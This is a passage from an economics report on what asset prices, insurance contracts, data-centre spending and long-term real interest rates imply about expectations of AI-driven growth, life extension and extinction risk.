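Narasimhan attributes about 40% of development time to waiting for information and to operational delays, which AI could cut sharply. The rest goes to animal studies, cell models and human trials, physical steps that he doesn't expect AI to shorten much. If AI removed the entire 40%, a twelve-year development would still take a little over seven years. A tenfold acceleration would reduce it to just over one year. Narasimhan sits on Anthropic's board, so he has little reason to understate what AI can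 do.

Treatments for ageing are the hardest to develop quickly. A cancer drug can shrink a tumour within weeks, but researchers may need years to learn whether a drug slows ageing. One proposed trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, would follow about 3,000 people in their late sixties and seventies for six years. Regulators could accept a faster measure, such as a blood test that reliably predicts how long people will live, but scientists would first have to show that drugs that improve the test result also lengthen life.

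### What longer lives are worth

The benefit of longer lives can be many times larger than the revenue from selling the treatments that extend them. *The economic value of targeting aging* (2021) estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth about $38 trillion to Americans. Estimates like this are based on the choices people make about small risks, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs.

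If a company sold such a treatment to 100 million Americans for $5,000 a year, its revenue would be $500 billion a year, around a tenth of current US health spending. At a discount rate of 10%, thirteen years of protected sales would be worth about $3.6 trillion at launch, or 9% of the benefit. A 5% royalty for an AI developer would be worth about $180 billion, or less than 0.5% of the benefit.

If the treatment added ten years instead of one, the benefit would be almost ten times as large. The seller probably couldn't raise its price tenfold, because at $50,000 a year per patient the treatment would cost about as much as all US health care does now. Governments would also face great pressure to control the price or override the patent. Radical life extension would still be very valuable to a company that owned the treatment outright, as the $3.6 trillion shows, but a company that only sold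 the scientists access to its model would earn a small part of that.

The prospect of longer lives can also affect AI companies through politics, by changing how much risk people will accept from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones compares the benefits of AI with the chance that it kills everyone. He finds that the acceptable risk can be much higher if AI also lengthens lives, because an extra healthy year, unlike an extra dollar, does not lose its value as people become richer.

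A simplified calculation illustrates the difference. US agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, this is about $325,000 a year, or roughly five times the average person's yearly spending. If that yearly spending is one unit, a year of life is worth 5 units and 40 years are worth 200. Under a standard assumption about how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer (a risk aversion of 2), even unlimited wealth raises the value of a year only to 6, for a total of 240. Someone offered this wealth would accept at most a 17% chance of immediate death, because an 83% chance of 240 units is worth about 200.

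If AI instead doubled her remaining life to 80 years without making her richer, the total would be 400 units, and she would accept a risk of up to 50%. The calculation ignores future generations and gives distant years the same weight as this one, so it probably overstates the risk most people would tolerate. Still, voters who expect AI to extend their lives have a reason to oppose a pause in its development, and their opposition would help AI companies even if those companies earned nothing from medicine.

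### Where would a belief in longer lives show up?

AI share prices are poor evidence of whether investors expect scientific progress to make lives much longer, because they depend on who owns the treatments. Contracts whose payments depend directly on how long people live should be more informative. The signs in this table are inferred from how those contracts work, not from how prices have responded to AI.

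| Contract or obligation | Effect if investors expect much longer lives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Life annuity, which pays an income until death | Costs more | The seller makes more payments |
| Term life insurance, which pays if the customer dies within a set period | Costs less | Fewer customers die within the period |
| Longevity swap | The pension scheme pays more | The other party takes on longer pensions |
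| Company pension liabilities | Rise | Retired staff draw pensions for longer |

Longer lives would raise the share prices of insurers that sell mostly life insurance and lower those of insurers that sell mostly annuities, but many insurers sell both.

Actuaries, who estimate these payments, do not assume a compressed century in their main forecasts. In recent reports, the US Social Security system's actuaries have assumed that death rates will fall by roughly 0.75% a year in the long run. British company pension schemes commonly assume 1.25% to 1.5%. Among older people, the yearly risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age, so ten years of improvement at 1.5% would give a 75-year-old about the same risk as someone a year and a half younger has now. If AI squeezed 50 years of such improvement into the decade, a 75-year-old would have the risk of today's 67-year-old, and with 100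 years, that of today's 59-year-old.

These assumptions are conventions based largely on past deaths, so they reveal little about what investors privately expect. But annuity prices are set in a market. In 2025, a 65-year-old American man could buy an income of roughly $7,500 a year for life with $100,000, or about $13.33 for each dollar of yearly income. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar a year costs $12.46 for 20 years and $17.16 for 40 years. If the seller had no expenses and assumed the buyer would live either 20 or 40 more years, the annuity's price would imply a 19% chance of the longer life.

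But the price can be explained without that belief. At an interest rate of 4.25%, payments of $1 a year for 20 years cost $13.29, almost exactly what the buyer paid. The seller's expenses and profit could also account for the difference. If the AI boom that lengthened lives also raised interest rates to 8%, $100,000 would buy about $8,400 a year for 40 years, so annuities would look cheaper even though everyone expected to live longer.

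Longevity swaps largely avoid this problem. In such a swap, a pension scheme makes a fixed series of payments, and an insurer or reinsurer pays the actual pensions for as long as the members live. Both sides are streams of future payments, so a change in interest rates affects them similarly.

Suppose a scheme pays 1,000 pensioners $10,000 a year each and expects 500 of them to be alive in 15 years. It would expect to pay $5 million in that year, or $7 million if new treatments kept 700 alive. A reinsurer that saw a 10% chance of this would expect to pay $5.2 million on average and would charge at least 4% more than the ordinary forecast. But a reinsurer that had never considered AI might charge the same 4% extra as compensation for risk. As with AI shares, a price change after relevant news would be more informative, but the parties rarely publish their prices.

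Most of these swaps also cover people who have already retired, many of whom would die before a treatment for ageing arrived. Contracts on younger workers' pensions would be better evidence of what investors expect. Even those might not reflect investors' beliefs about the most extreme futures. A reinsurer whose customers all lived to 150 could go bankrupt, so a pension scheme has little reason to pay for protection against that outcome.

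Companies that promised their workers a pension for life have a similar exposure. At an interest rate of 5%, paying a pension for 28 years instead of 20 raises its cost today by about 20%. A company with $10 billion of such promises would owe about $2 billion more. Investors who expected this should pay less for its shares, although the effect would be hard to detect if AI also changed the company's profits.

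Longer lives should affect saving too, but the direction depends on how long people work. Someone who works for 40 years, spends 20 in retirement and wants to spend the same amount every year must save a third of her income, ignoring interest. If she expects to live 20 years longer and retires at the same age, she must save half. If she stays healthy and works through all the extra years, she needs to save only a quarter. More saving would tend to lower interest rates and expected rapid growth would tend to raise them, so the two together could leave rates almost unchanged.

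## What growth does spending on data centres imply?

Spending on data centres reflects what managers expect from AI, so Wachter and Wachter use it to estimate how productive AI would have to become for the investment to pay off. They conclude that the AI businesses of five large technology companies would have to become about 2.7 times as productive, which would add roughly 5% to US output by 2030. That is much more than some economists expect from AI, but far less than full automation would bring.

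### How much the companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most investment in AI infrastructure. Their combined capital spending was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024. The table shows the most relevant years, in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, as forecast in June | 2026, latest guidance | 2027, estimate |
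|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | about 74 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | about 800 | 1,090 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the latest guidance for the first four companies. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its figure is the average of two financial years reported in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (IBTimes Australia, 2026).

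Wachter and Wachter estimated each company's 2027 spending from its contracts, leases and planned capacity, because none of the five had published a figure at the time. Their total still looks reasonable. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Spending of $1,090 billion would equal about 3.4% of US GDP, more than twice the share that telecommunications spending reached at the peak of the late-1990s boom. The comparison is rough because some of the money is spent outside the US. In their most recent quarter, the five companies spent $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

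### From spending to productivity

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people believe or want from what they do. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that investors require a 15% return, so a dollar of equipment has to bring in 40 cents a year. Companies pursue their best opportunities first, so each additional dollar brings in less than the one before. They stop buying when the last dollar brings in 40 cents.

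Suppose a company now wants 2.7 times as much equipment. If nothing else had changed, the last dollar spent on it would bring in only about 21 cents a year under the paper's assumptions, less than the equipment loses in value. The purchase makes sense only if the company's AI business has become more productive. In the model, the equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so its productivity must also be 2.7 times as high. Once the equipment is in place, output is 2.7 times as high too.

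To get the number, Wachter and Wachter assume that in 2022 the companies were only replacing worn-out equipment. If $155 billion was 25% of their capital, they had $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they invest a total of $2,452 billion. Let F be the factor by which productivity rose. The money has to replace a quarter of the old capital in the first year, expand the capital from $620 billion to F times that amount, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

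620 × [0.25 + (F − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × F] = 2,452

F = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

About half of the money, $1,250 billion, is spent on replacing equipment during the last three years, so the result depends on how long chips last. The next table shows how the factor changes with this and other assumptions. Only the first and fourth rows are the paper's own results.

| Assumption | Productivity factor |
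|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's main case | 2.7 |
| Latest guidance for 2026, Bank of America's figure for 2027 | 2.8 |
| Spending in 2027 stays at $755 billion | 2.4 |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year | 2.2 |
| Capital added up year by year as the companies spend | 3.5 |

The last figure is higher because the formula puts the whole expansion in the first year, which gives the new equipment three years to wear out. Most of the spending actually comes in 2026 and 2027, so more of the equipment will still be in use at the end of 2027.

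Some of the $155 billion spent in 2022 went to warehouses and offices. Leaving those out raises the factor, but the higher factor then applies to a smaller AI sector, and the two changes cancel out. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and non-AI spending stayed constant, the factor would be 4.4, but the companies would have added the same $1,047 billion of AI capital. The effect on GDP therefore depends much more on how much spending has risen than on how much of the 2022 spending counts as AI.

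### Three scenarios to 2030

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter stresses that the factor of 2.7 applies to AI capital, not the whole economy. The AI sector produced about 3.1% of output before the boom. If the sector's output grows to 2.7 times that level, it adds 1.7 × 3.1%, or a little over 5%, to GDP. She compares the yearly effect to that of the 1990s information technology boom.

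Wachter and Wachter then ask what would happen if AI had more booms of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | Growth added by AI by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% | $1,186 billion |
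| "Singularity" | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% | $3,192 billion |

The paper's introduction gives growth of about 40% for the last scenario, but the abstract and conclusion agree with the 58% in its table of results.

Only the moderate scenario follows from the spending. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% chance of a boom to represent the greatest possible uncertainty about whether one will happen, and did not derive it from the investment data. With their probabilities, AI adds an average of 26% to GDP, and more than half of that comes from the singularity scenario. With a 10% chance of a boom each year, the average would be about 9%.

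The moderate scenario is compatible with ordinary commercial success but would still be bad for chip makers. Yearly investment would fall 60%, from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion, even though all the earlier spending had paid off. Nvidia's shareholders need AI to keep improving, or at least customers to keep expecting that it will.

The scenarios also help to judge the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic need. In the model's moderate scenario, the AI sector produces about $2 trillion a year in 2030, compared with $5.5 trillion in the transformative one. If later booms arrive at the average rate discussed below, these figures grow to about $3 trillion and $8 trillion by 2036. At the autumn valuations, the demanding case ($4.21 trillion of combined revenue) therefore seems to need at least one more boom, while the favourable case ($1.11 trillion) does not. The comparison is only about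 scale, because the developers pass much of their revenue on to cloud companies and the model doesn't treat the two separately.

Amodei's forecast would require even more growth. Wachter and Wachter divide the $52 trillion a year that his "country of geniuses" would add by the AI sector's expected output after 2027, which they put at $2.34 trillion. The sector would have to grow to 22 times that size, equivalent to about three further booms, one more than in the singularity scenario. Their assumptions actually imply output closer to $2 trillion, so the sector would have to grow slightly more.

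### The chance of a boom after 2030

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the probability of a boom after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 had a price-dividend ratio of about 94, equivalent to a dividend yield of 1.06% a year. They assume that shareholders require a real return of about 8%, which is the 2.7% yield on 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds plus 5% for the risk of owning shares, rounded up. Since the dividend yield provides only about 1 percentage point of that return, dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest.

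Wachter and Wachter attribute all of this growth to AI booms. A boom raises productivity by 169%, so if the probability of a boom each year is p, average growth is 1.69p. Growth of 7% therefore implies a probability of about 4% a year. At that rate, there is a 56% chance of at least one boom in twenty years.

This is the weakest step in the paper, because the S&P 500 includes banks, oil companies and supermarkets, whose dividends would grow somewhat without AI. Elsewhere, Wachter and Wachter assume ordinary growth of 2.5% a year. Subtracting it leaves 4.5% for AI and lowers the yearly probability to 2.7%. Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. If buybacks are as large as dividends, the probability falls to about 2%.

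The method can also be tested on share prices in early 2000, when the dividend yield was only slightly above 1% and long-term inflation-protected bonds yielded about 4%. It would have given expected growth of roughly 8% a year, and so a slightly higher chance of booms than today. High share prices may reflect optimism about AI, a low required return or a bubble.

### Interest rates and the return on shares

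The prospect of further booms should also affect what investors earn. For investors with a risk aversion of 3, Wachter and Wachter report that the safe real interest rate would rise by about half a percentage point and the equity premium, the extra return investors require for owning shares, by about 3 points. These headline figures describe an economy that consists almost entirely of AI. The effects are smaller while AI is still only part of the economy:

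| State of the economy | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| After the moderate scenario | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| After the transformative scenario | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| After the singularity scenario | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI makes up almost the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

The equity premium rises because shares pay best after a boom, when investors value an extra dollar least. Uncertainty leads people to save more, which limits the rise in safe interest rates.

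The changes in the table are more informative than the levels, because without AI booms the model produces an equity premium of 0.39%, far below the 5% used to interpret the S&P 500. The changes also affect the original calculation, which assumes that companies' required return stays the same. If that return rose by the full 3.7 percentage points, equipment would have to earn more to be worth buying, and the productivity factor would be about 3.1 instead of 2.7.

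### Why other estimates are lower

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. He reckoned that the tasks AI could affect make up about 20% of the work in the economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within a decade, or 4.6% of all work. If AI cut the cost of this work by about 14%, the total saving would be 4.6% × 14%, or roughly 0.7%.

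Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario adds 5.4% to GDP, almost eight times Acemoglu's estimate. Their figure includes the output of additional equipment, while his covers only productivity. In their model, a boom would raise the AI sector's output by 93% before companies bought any more equipment. That would add 2.9% to GDP, about four times Acemoglu's figure. Doubling both the share of work that AI takes on and the saving on each task in Acemoglu's estimate would close most of this remaining gap.

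Such changes are quite plausible. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on early studies of writing and customer service, done before today's AI agents existed. Later in 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put a range of other estimates into his formula. Their results ran from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The median was 0.68, about the same for one year as Acemoglu's estimate for ten.

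Wachter and Wachter may also overestimate growth, because they hold the output of the rest of the economy fixed and count all of the AI sector's extra output as an addition to GDP. If a company cancels a $100,000 software contract and spends the money on AI instead, the AI sector grows but total spending stays the same. If half of the AI sector's extra output replaced other companies' sales, the moderate scenario would add 2.7% to GDP instead of 5.4%.

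The model also errs in the other direction. Wachter acknowledged on the Capitol Forum call that it leaves out the benefits to other industries when AI makes their work cheaper. Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only a small part of the value they create suggests that these benefits could be large.

### Could the companies be investing too much?

Wachter and Wachter point out that companies in a race can invest more than their market can repay. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will be worth $1 trillion to the winner and nothing to the others. If each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, each is willing to spend up to $600 billion. Together they could spend $3 trillion on a $1 trillion prize, although each considers its own investment sensible.

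Some of the companies seem to be investing to secure a leading position. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in April that the company did not have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Meta had just raised its spending forecast by $10 billion.

In reply, Wachter and Wachter suppose that each company acts as if it will be the only survivor. They repeat the calculation separately for each one:

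| Company | Productivity factor |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.0 |
| Meta | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 6.1 |

Even Amazon's spending makes sense only if its productivity doubles, so the result does not depend on adding the companies together. But this only partly answers the objection, because a manager who expects to take her rivals' customers will invest more even if AI makes nothing more productive. Her optimism would appear in the calculation as a rise in productivity, yet the five companies cannot all win the same customers. Wachter and Wachter accept that if some of them fail, less equipment will remain in use and GDP will grow less.

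Amazon's cloud business has $578 billion of orders, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), and Oracle has $664 billion of contracted future revenue. Some of these orders come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on the two developers' commitments. Data-centre spending is therefore not independent evidence that the developers' valuations are right. If OpenAI and Anthropic have overestimated their sales, Amazon may have built too much because it believed them.

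The fibre-optic boom of the 1990s shows how inferring growth from spending can go wrong. Telecommunications companies laid far more cable than their customers needed at the time, and several went bankrupt. An economist using Wachter and Wachter's method in 1999 would have inferred a large rise in the industry's productivity from its spending. Wachter agrees that the AI build-out resembles this episode, but she points out that the cables are all in use today. She also warns against drawing too strong a lesson from the episode, since companies can also invest too little.

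Unused AI chips would be worth much less to later users than unused cables were. Equipment that depreciates by 25% a year keeps only about 10% of its value after eight years. Buildings and power connections last longer, but they account for only about a third of the cost of an AI data centre. If demand arrives in 2035 instead of 2028, the companies will have to buy most of the equipment again.

Wachter and Wachter say they measure the boom that managers believe has happened, which may differ from the actual one. On the call, Wachter confirmed that all the results rest on the assumption that companies invest sensibly, which she defended by pointing to the large companies' good record over the past twenty years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, claims a "clear line of sight to attractive financial returns", according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026), and sales at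 Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% in the third quarter. But Jassy has an incentive to sound confident, because he is asking shareholders to pay for $220 billion of investment.

Many of those shareholders are less confident. In October, Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, but its shares fell 12.3% in a day. PYMNTS reports that in a November Bank of America survey of fund managers, only 16% wanted companies to increase their capital spending, and 52% expected at least one of the largest AI cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. But investors have sometimes rewarded the spending. In July, Microsoft gained $450 billion of market value in a day after reporting its fastest cloud growth in four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

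The shareholders who determine a company's valuation can disagree for years with the managers who decide how much it builds. If shareholders think much of the spending will be wasted, the share price of Amazon or Alphabet reflects less growth than its managers are building for.

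## Do long-term interest rates point to explosive growth or extinction?

If investors were confident that AI would soon bring either explosive growth or human extinction, long-term real interest rates should be far higher than they are. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online essay in January 2023. They define explosive growth as economic growth of at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the normal pace.

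Today's long-term yields are hard to reconcile with investors being nearly certain of either explosive growth or extinction, but they are quite compatible with investors seeing a one-in-ten chance of one of them.

### Where the equation comes from

Suppose someone saves one more dollar this year and spends it next year with interest. She gives up a dollar of consumption now and gets 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. If that is a good trade, she and everyone like her will save more, and the extra savings push r down. The rate settles where the loss and the gain are equal:

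u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × E[u′(C₁)]

Here u′(C) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes C, ρ is impatience, δ is the chance that humanity dies out within the year, and E is the average over possible futures. Economists often assume that u′(C) = 1/C^γ. Someone who consumes twice as much then values an extra dollar half as highly if γ is 1, and a quarter as highly if γ is 2. So γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption and, in this simple model, also how averse they are to risk.

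If consumption grows at an average rate g, with variance v and a bell-shaped distribution, taking logarithms of both sides gives approximately

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

Impatience, extinction risk and growth discourage saving and so raise the interest rate, while uncertainty encourages saving and lowers it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this equation with extinction risk included in ρ. Its benchmark values are ρ = 1% and γ = 1.

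| What people expect | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3% | 5% |
| 2% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction | 4% | 6% |
| 30% growth | 31% | 61% |

The table leaves out uncertainty about growth, which hardly affects the interest rate in normal times. If growth typically varies by two percentage points from year to year, the last term lowers the rate by 0.02 percentage points when γ is 1.

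In the middle row, a 1% yearly risk of extinction adds up to a 26% chance over thirty years, yet it raises the interest rate by only one percentage point. An extra point of ordinary growth would raise the rate by the same amount, so bonds are hard to use as a warning of extinction.

### Do interest rates follow growth in practice?

The theory would be of little use if real rates did not depend on growth, and several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship between the two. Chow and colleagues blame this partly on poor measurement. Most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so researchers have to subtract expected inflation to get the real rate. Earlier studies usually estimated expected inflation from past inflation.

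In their November 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues instead used yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed. For a larger group of countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' predictions of inflation over the next ten years from ordinary 10-year bond yields. The forecasts cover 89 countries and also include expected growth. Chow and colleagues adjusted both kinds of yield for the risk of government default, using the price of insurance against it.

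In the sample of about 400 observations from inflation-linked bonds, each additional percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.60 to 0.65 points higher. In the larger sample, with up to 2,036 observations, the increase was 0.19 points. The paper's preferred regressions compare changes in real rates with changes in expected growth, and they show an average effect of 0.53 points. At that rate, a jump from 2% to 30% growth would raise real rates by about 15 points, which is less than the 28 points in the benchmark calculation but still unmistakable.

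This is decent evidence that the mechanism exists, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in an AI boom. Expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates, and no more than a tenth in the regressions on changes. To keep out noisy data, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. They report that the results point in the same direction without this filter, but the estimates come from small movements in growth forecasts. Applying them to an extra 28 percentage points of growth means extrapolating far beyond the data.

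They also found that high real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The British data, the longest of the four, begin in 1985, so they cover fewer than two separate 20-year periods. Ageing populations could have pushed both growth and interest rates down over those decades.

According to Andrews and Farboodi, the latest version of the paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (June 2026), again finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and realised growth across countries.

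### What the authors concluded, then and now

At the end of 2022, 10-year and 30-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds (TIPS) both yielded 1.6%. In their January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues concluded from these yields that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and someone could make a fortune by betting that real rates would rise. They estimated that such an error would leave at least $1 trillion in unclaimed profit in the Treasury market alone.

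Real yields have risen. Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, in an interview published as Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. Wachter and Wachter used 2.7% for May. The 10-year yield, which is usually lower, stayed near 2% for most of 2025.

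His 2026 conclusion is narrower than his 2023 one. He said that investors do not foresee 30% growth in the next five or ten years, or "maybe even the next 20", at least not with much confidence. He thinks explosive growth is quite possible in the long run, and that a boom like the late 1990s is plausible sooner. He also conceded that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth instead of the usual 2% or 3%.

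### Why have real yields risen?

Many estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would hold once temporary shocks had faded, have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. This may be because investors have begun to take AI more seriously, but there are more ordinary explanations. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to separate some of these explanations in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*. They used four statistical models of bond prices to produce daily estimates of what investors expected the natural rate to be five to ten years later.

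Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes in their estimates during three-day windows around different kinds of news. Windows around fiscal news, such as election results and budget votes in Congress, accounted for about 20% of the rise. They consider this figure generous because they counted so many events as fiscal news. Windows around Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of the rise, although the same method captures essentially all of the decline in long-term rates before the pandemic. They call the rise a puzzle. Their estimates fell around AI news, which the next section examines.

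The 20% figure may understate how much deficits matter, because investors can learn about government borrowing gradually, from hundreds of small reports, and a method based on short windows misses what they learn outside those windows.

Inflation risk should have little direct effect on TIPS yields, because the bonds' payments rise with consumer prices. It can still raise yields indirectly if investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight inflation with higher rates. Halperin thinks this explains much of the increase in yields since the pandemic. TIPS also repay at least their original face value, so if investors expected AI to make prices fall for years, they would expect a higher real return than the quoted yield.

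The AI boom itself may also be raising long-term interest rates, since technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* reports that they have issued more than $300 billion of bonds, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compares the effect to increasing the supply of long-term Treasury bonds by more than 10%. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion of AI investment over five years and thinks this spending may be a bigger influence on bonds than the recent oil shock.

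Borrowing on this scale raises interest rates now, whether or not the data centres pay off. So AI could be the main reason real yields have risen even if investors don't expect an economic revolution. Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch note that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI will hold inflation down and leave room for lower rates.

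### How much could these yields hide?

An inflation-adjusted bond that pays $1 in thirty years will be worth nothing if humanity has died out by then. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance of that, they will pay 10% less for the bond. Spread over thirty years, that discount raises the yearly yield by only about 0.35 percentage points.

| Chance of extinction before the bond pays | Added to the 10-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
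|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

A boom has nearly the same effect. Suppose the economy grows at 2% for twenty years and then at 30% for ten. People would then consume about 20 times as much as today, compared with 1.8 times under normal growth. With γ = 1, a dollar would be worth 9% as much to them as it would without the boom. A 10% chance of this future adds 0.32 percentage points to the 30-year yield.

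Real yields have risen by about three points since early 2022, when the 30-year yield was below zero. Economists cannot fully explain that rise, so nobody could detect an effect of a third of a point within it. The bond market is therefore consistent with the earlier example of an investor who would pay Anthropic's listing price because she sees an 11% chance of an economic revolution.

If investors saw a 50% chance that 30% growth would begin in five years, the 10-year real yield should be about 4.3 percentage points higher than otherwise, or above 6% today. Bond investors as a group do not appear to put the odds anywhere near that high, unless something else is holding yields down.

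Fear of a bad economy could be offsetting the effect of a possible boom on long-term interest rates, because bond prices give extra weight to futures in which people are poor. With γ = 2, a chance of just over 4% that consumption will not grow at all for thirty years would cancel the effect of a 10% chance of the boom, so investors could believe in both without any change in the 30-year yield.

Chow and colleagues reply that the core argument still holds under uncertainty, as long as the average over futures gives more weight to those in which money is scarce. They are right, but this weighting allows the two extremes to cancel. Their reply is stronger against confident forecasts. In this example, stagnation could not offset a boom with a probability above about 70%, because the remaining futures would be too unlikely.

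### Growth in what?

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Making more of the same goods differs from inventing new ones. Someone who expects to have ten times as much food, clothing and furniture has little reason to save. But suppose she earns $50,000 now, expects to earn $500,000 in ten years, and thinks a treatment that restores her youth will then cost $2 million. She has an excellent reason to save, even though she will be rich by today's standards.

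Chow and colleagues accept the point in their 2023 draft, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however much people consume. In that case, a boom need not raise interest rates. They add a similar exception for people who care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. If growth raised everyone's consumption equally, such people would feel no richer and would save as before.

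How much this matters depends on what AI would produce. Cheap versions of existing services would raise rates in the usual way. Radical life extension might not, especially if the treatments were expensive at first. But the prospect of extinction should raise real rates regardless of what people want to buy.

### Would people facing doom really spend more?

Some critics doubt that a person who feared extinction would spend her savings. She might sensibly plan only for the futures in which she survives, because she would need the money then and would lose little by having saved it if she died.

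The equation already accounts for the chance that the saver survives. A 1% risk of extinction makes saving only 1% less attractive, so the equation predicts slightly lower saving and a slightly higher interest rate. The critics need to show that people ignore the risk altogether.

Evidence on individuals suggests that long-term interest rates don't point to explosive growth or extinction. Chow and colleagues cite a study from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people expected others to outlive them, which may affect their plans differently from a threat to everyone.

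There is little evidence on how shared threats affect saving, and it conflicts. In their January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues wrote that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less, but their November draft reported that these people saved more. The essay is probably right about at least one of the surveys, because the study based on that survey is titled *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Nuclear war is also a poor proxy for extinction, because many people would survive it and need their savings.

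### Who would bet on it?

Prices reflect a correct forecast only if people who hold it trade on it, and bets on the distant future are unattractive. An investor who correctly predicts extinction cannot collect her winnings afterwards, and one who correctly predicts unlimited abundance will hardly need them. Both have to profit before the event, which requires other investors to adopt their view while they can still afford to hold the bet.

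Someone who bet against a 30-year real bond at the end of 2022 would have profited by March 2026. The price of a bond that makes its whole payment at maturity fell by about 22% after inflation over that period. But the bet would have made money whether the cause was AI, deficits or the Federal Reserve. If yields had first gone back below zero, she could have lost heavily despite being right about AI.

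Many investors also hold long-term bonds for reasons unrelated to growth. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. A buyer who held it to maturity would get back only about 30% of her purchasing power. British pension funds buy many of these bonds to match the inflation-linked pensions they have promised. Their demand can keep yields low even if their managers expect rapid growth.

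### Competing for a share of the future

The standard argument treats the economy as one household, so it leaves out who gets the gains. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) focuses on how those gains are distributed. In the model, AI takes over work and the income from it goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of this automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand.

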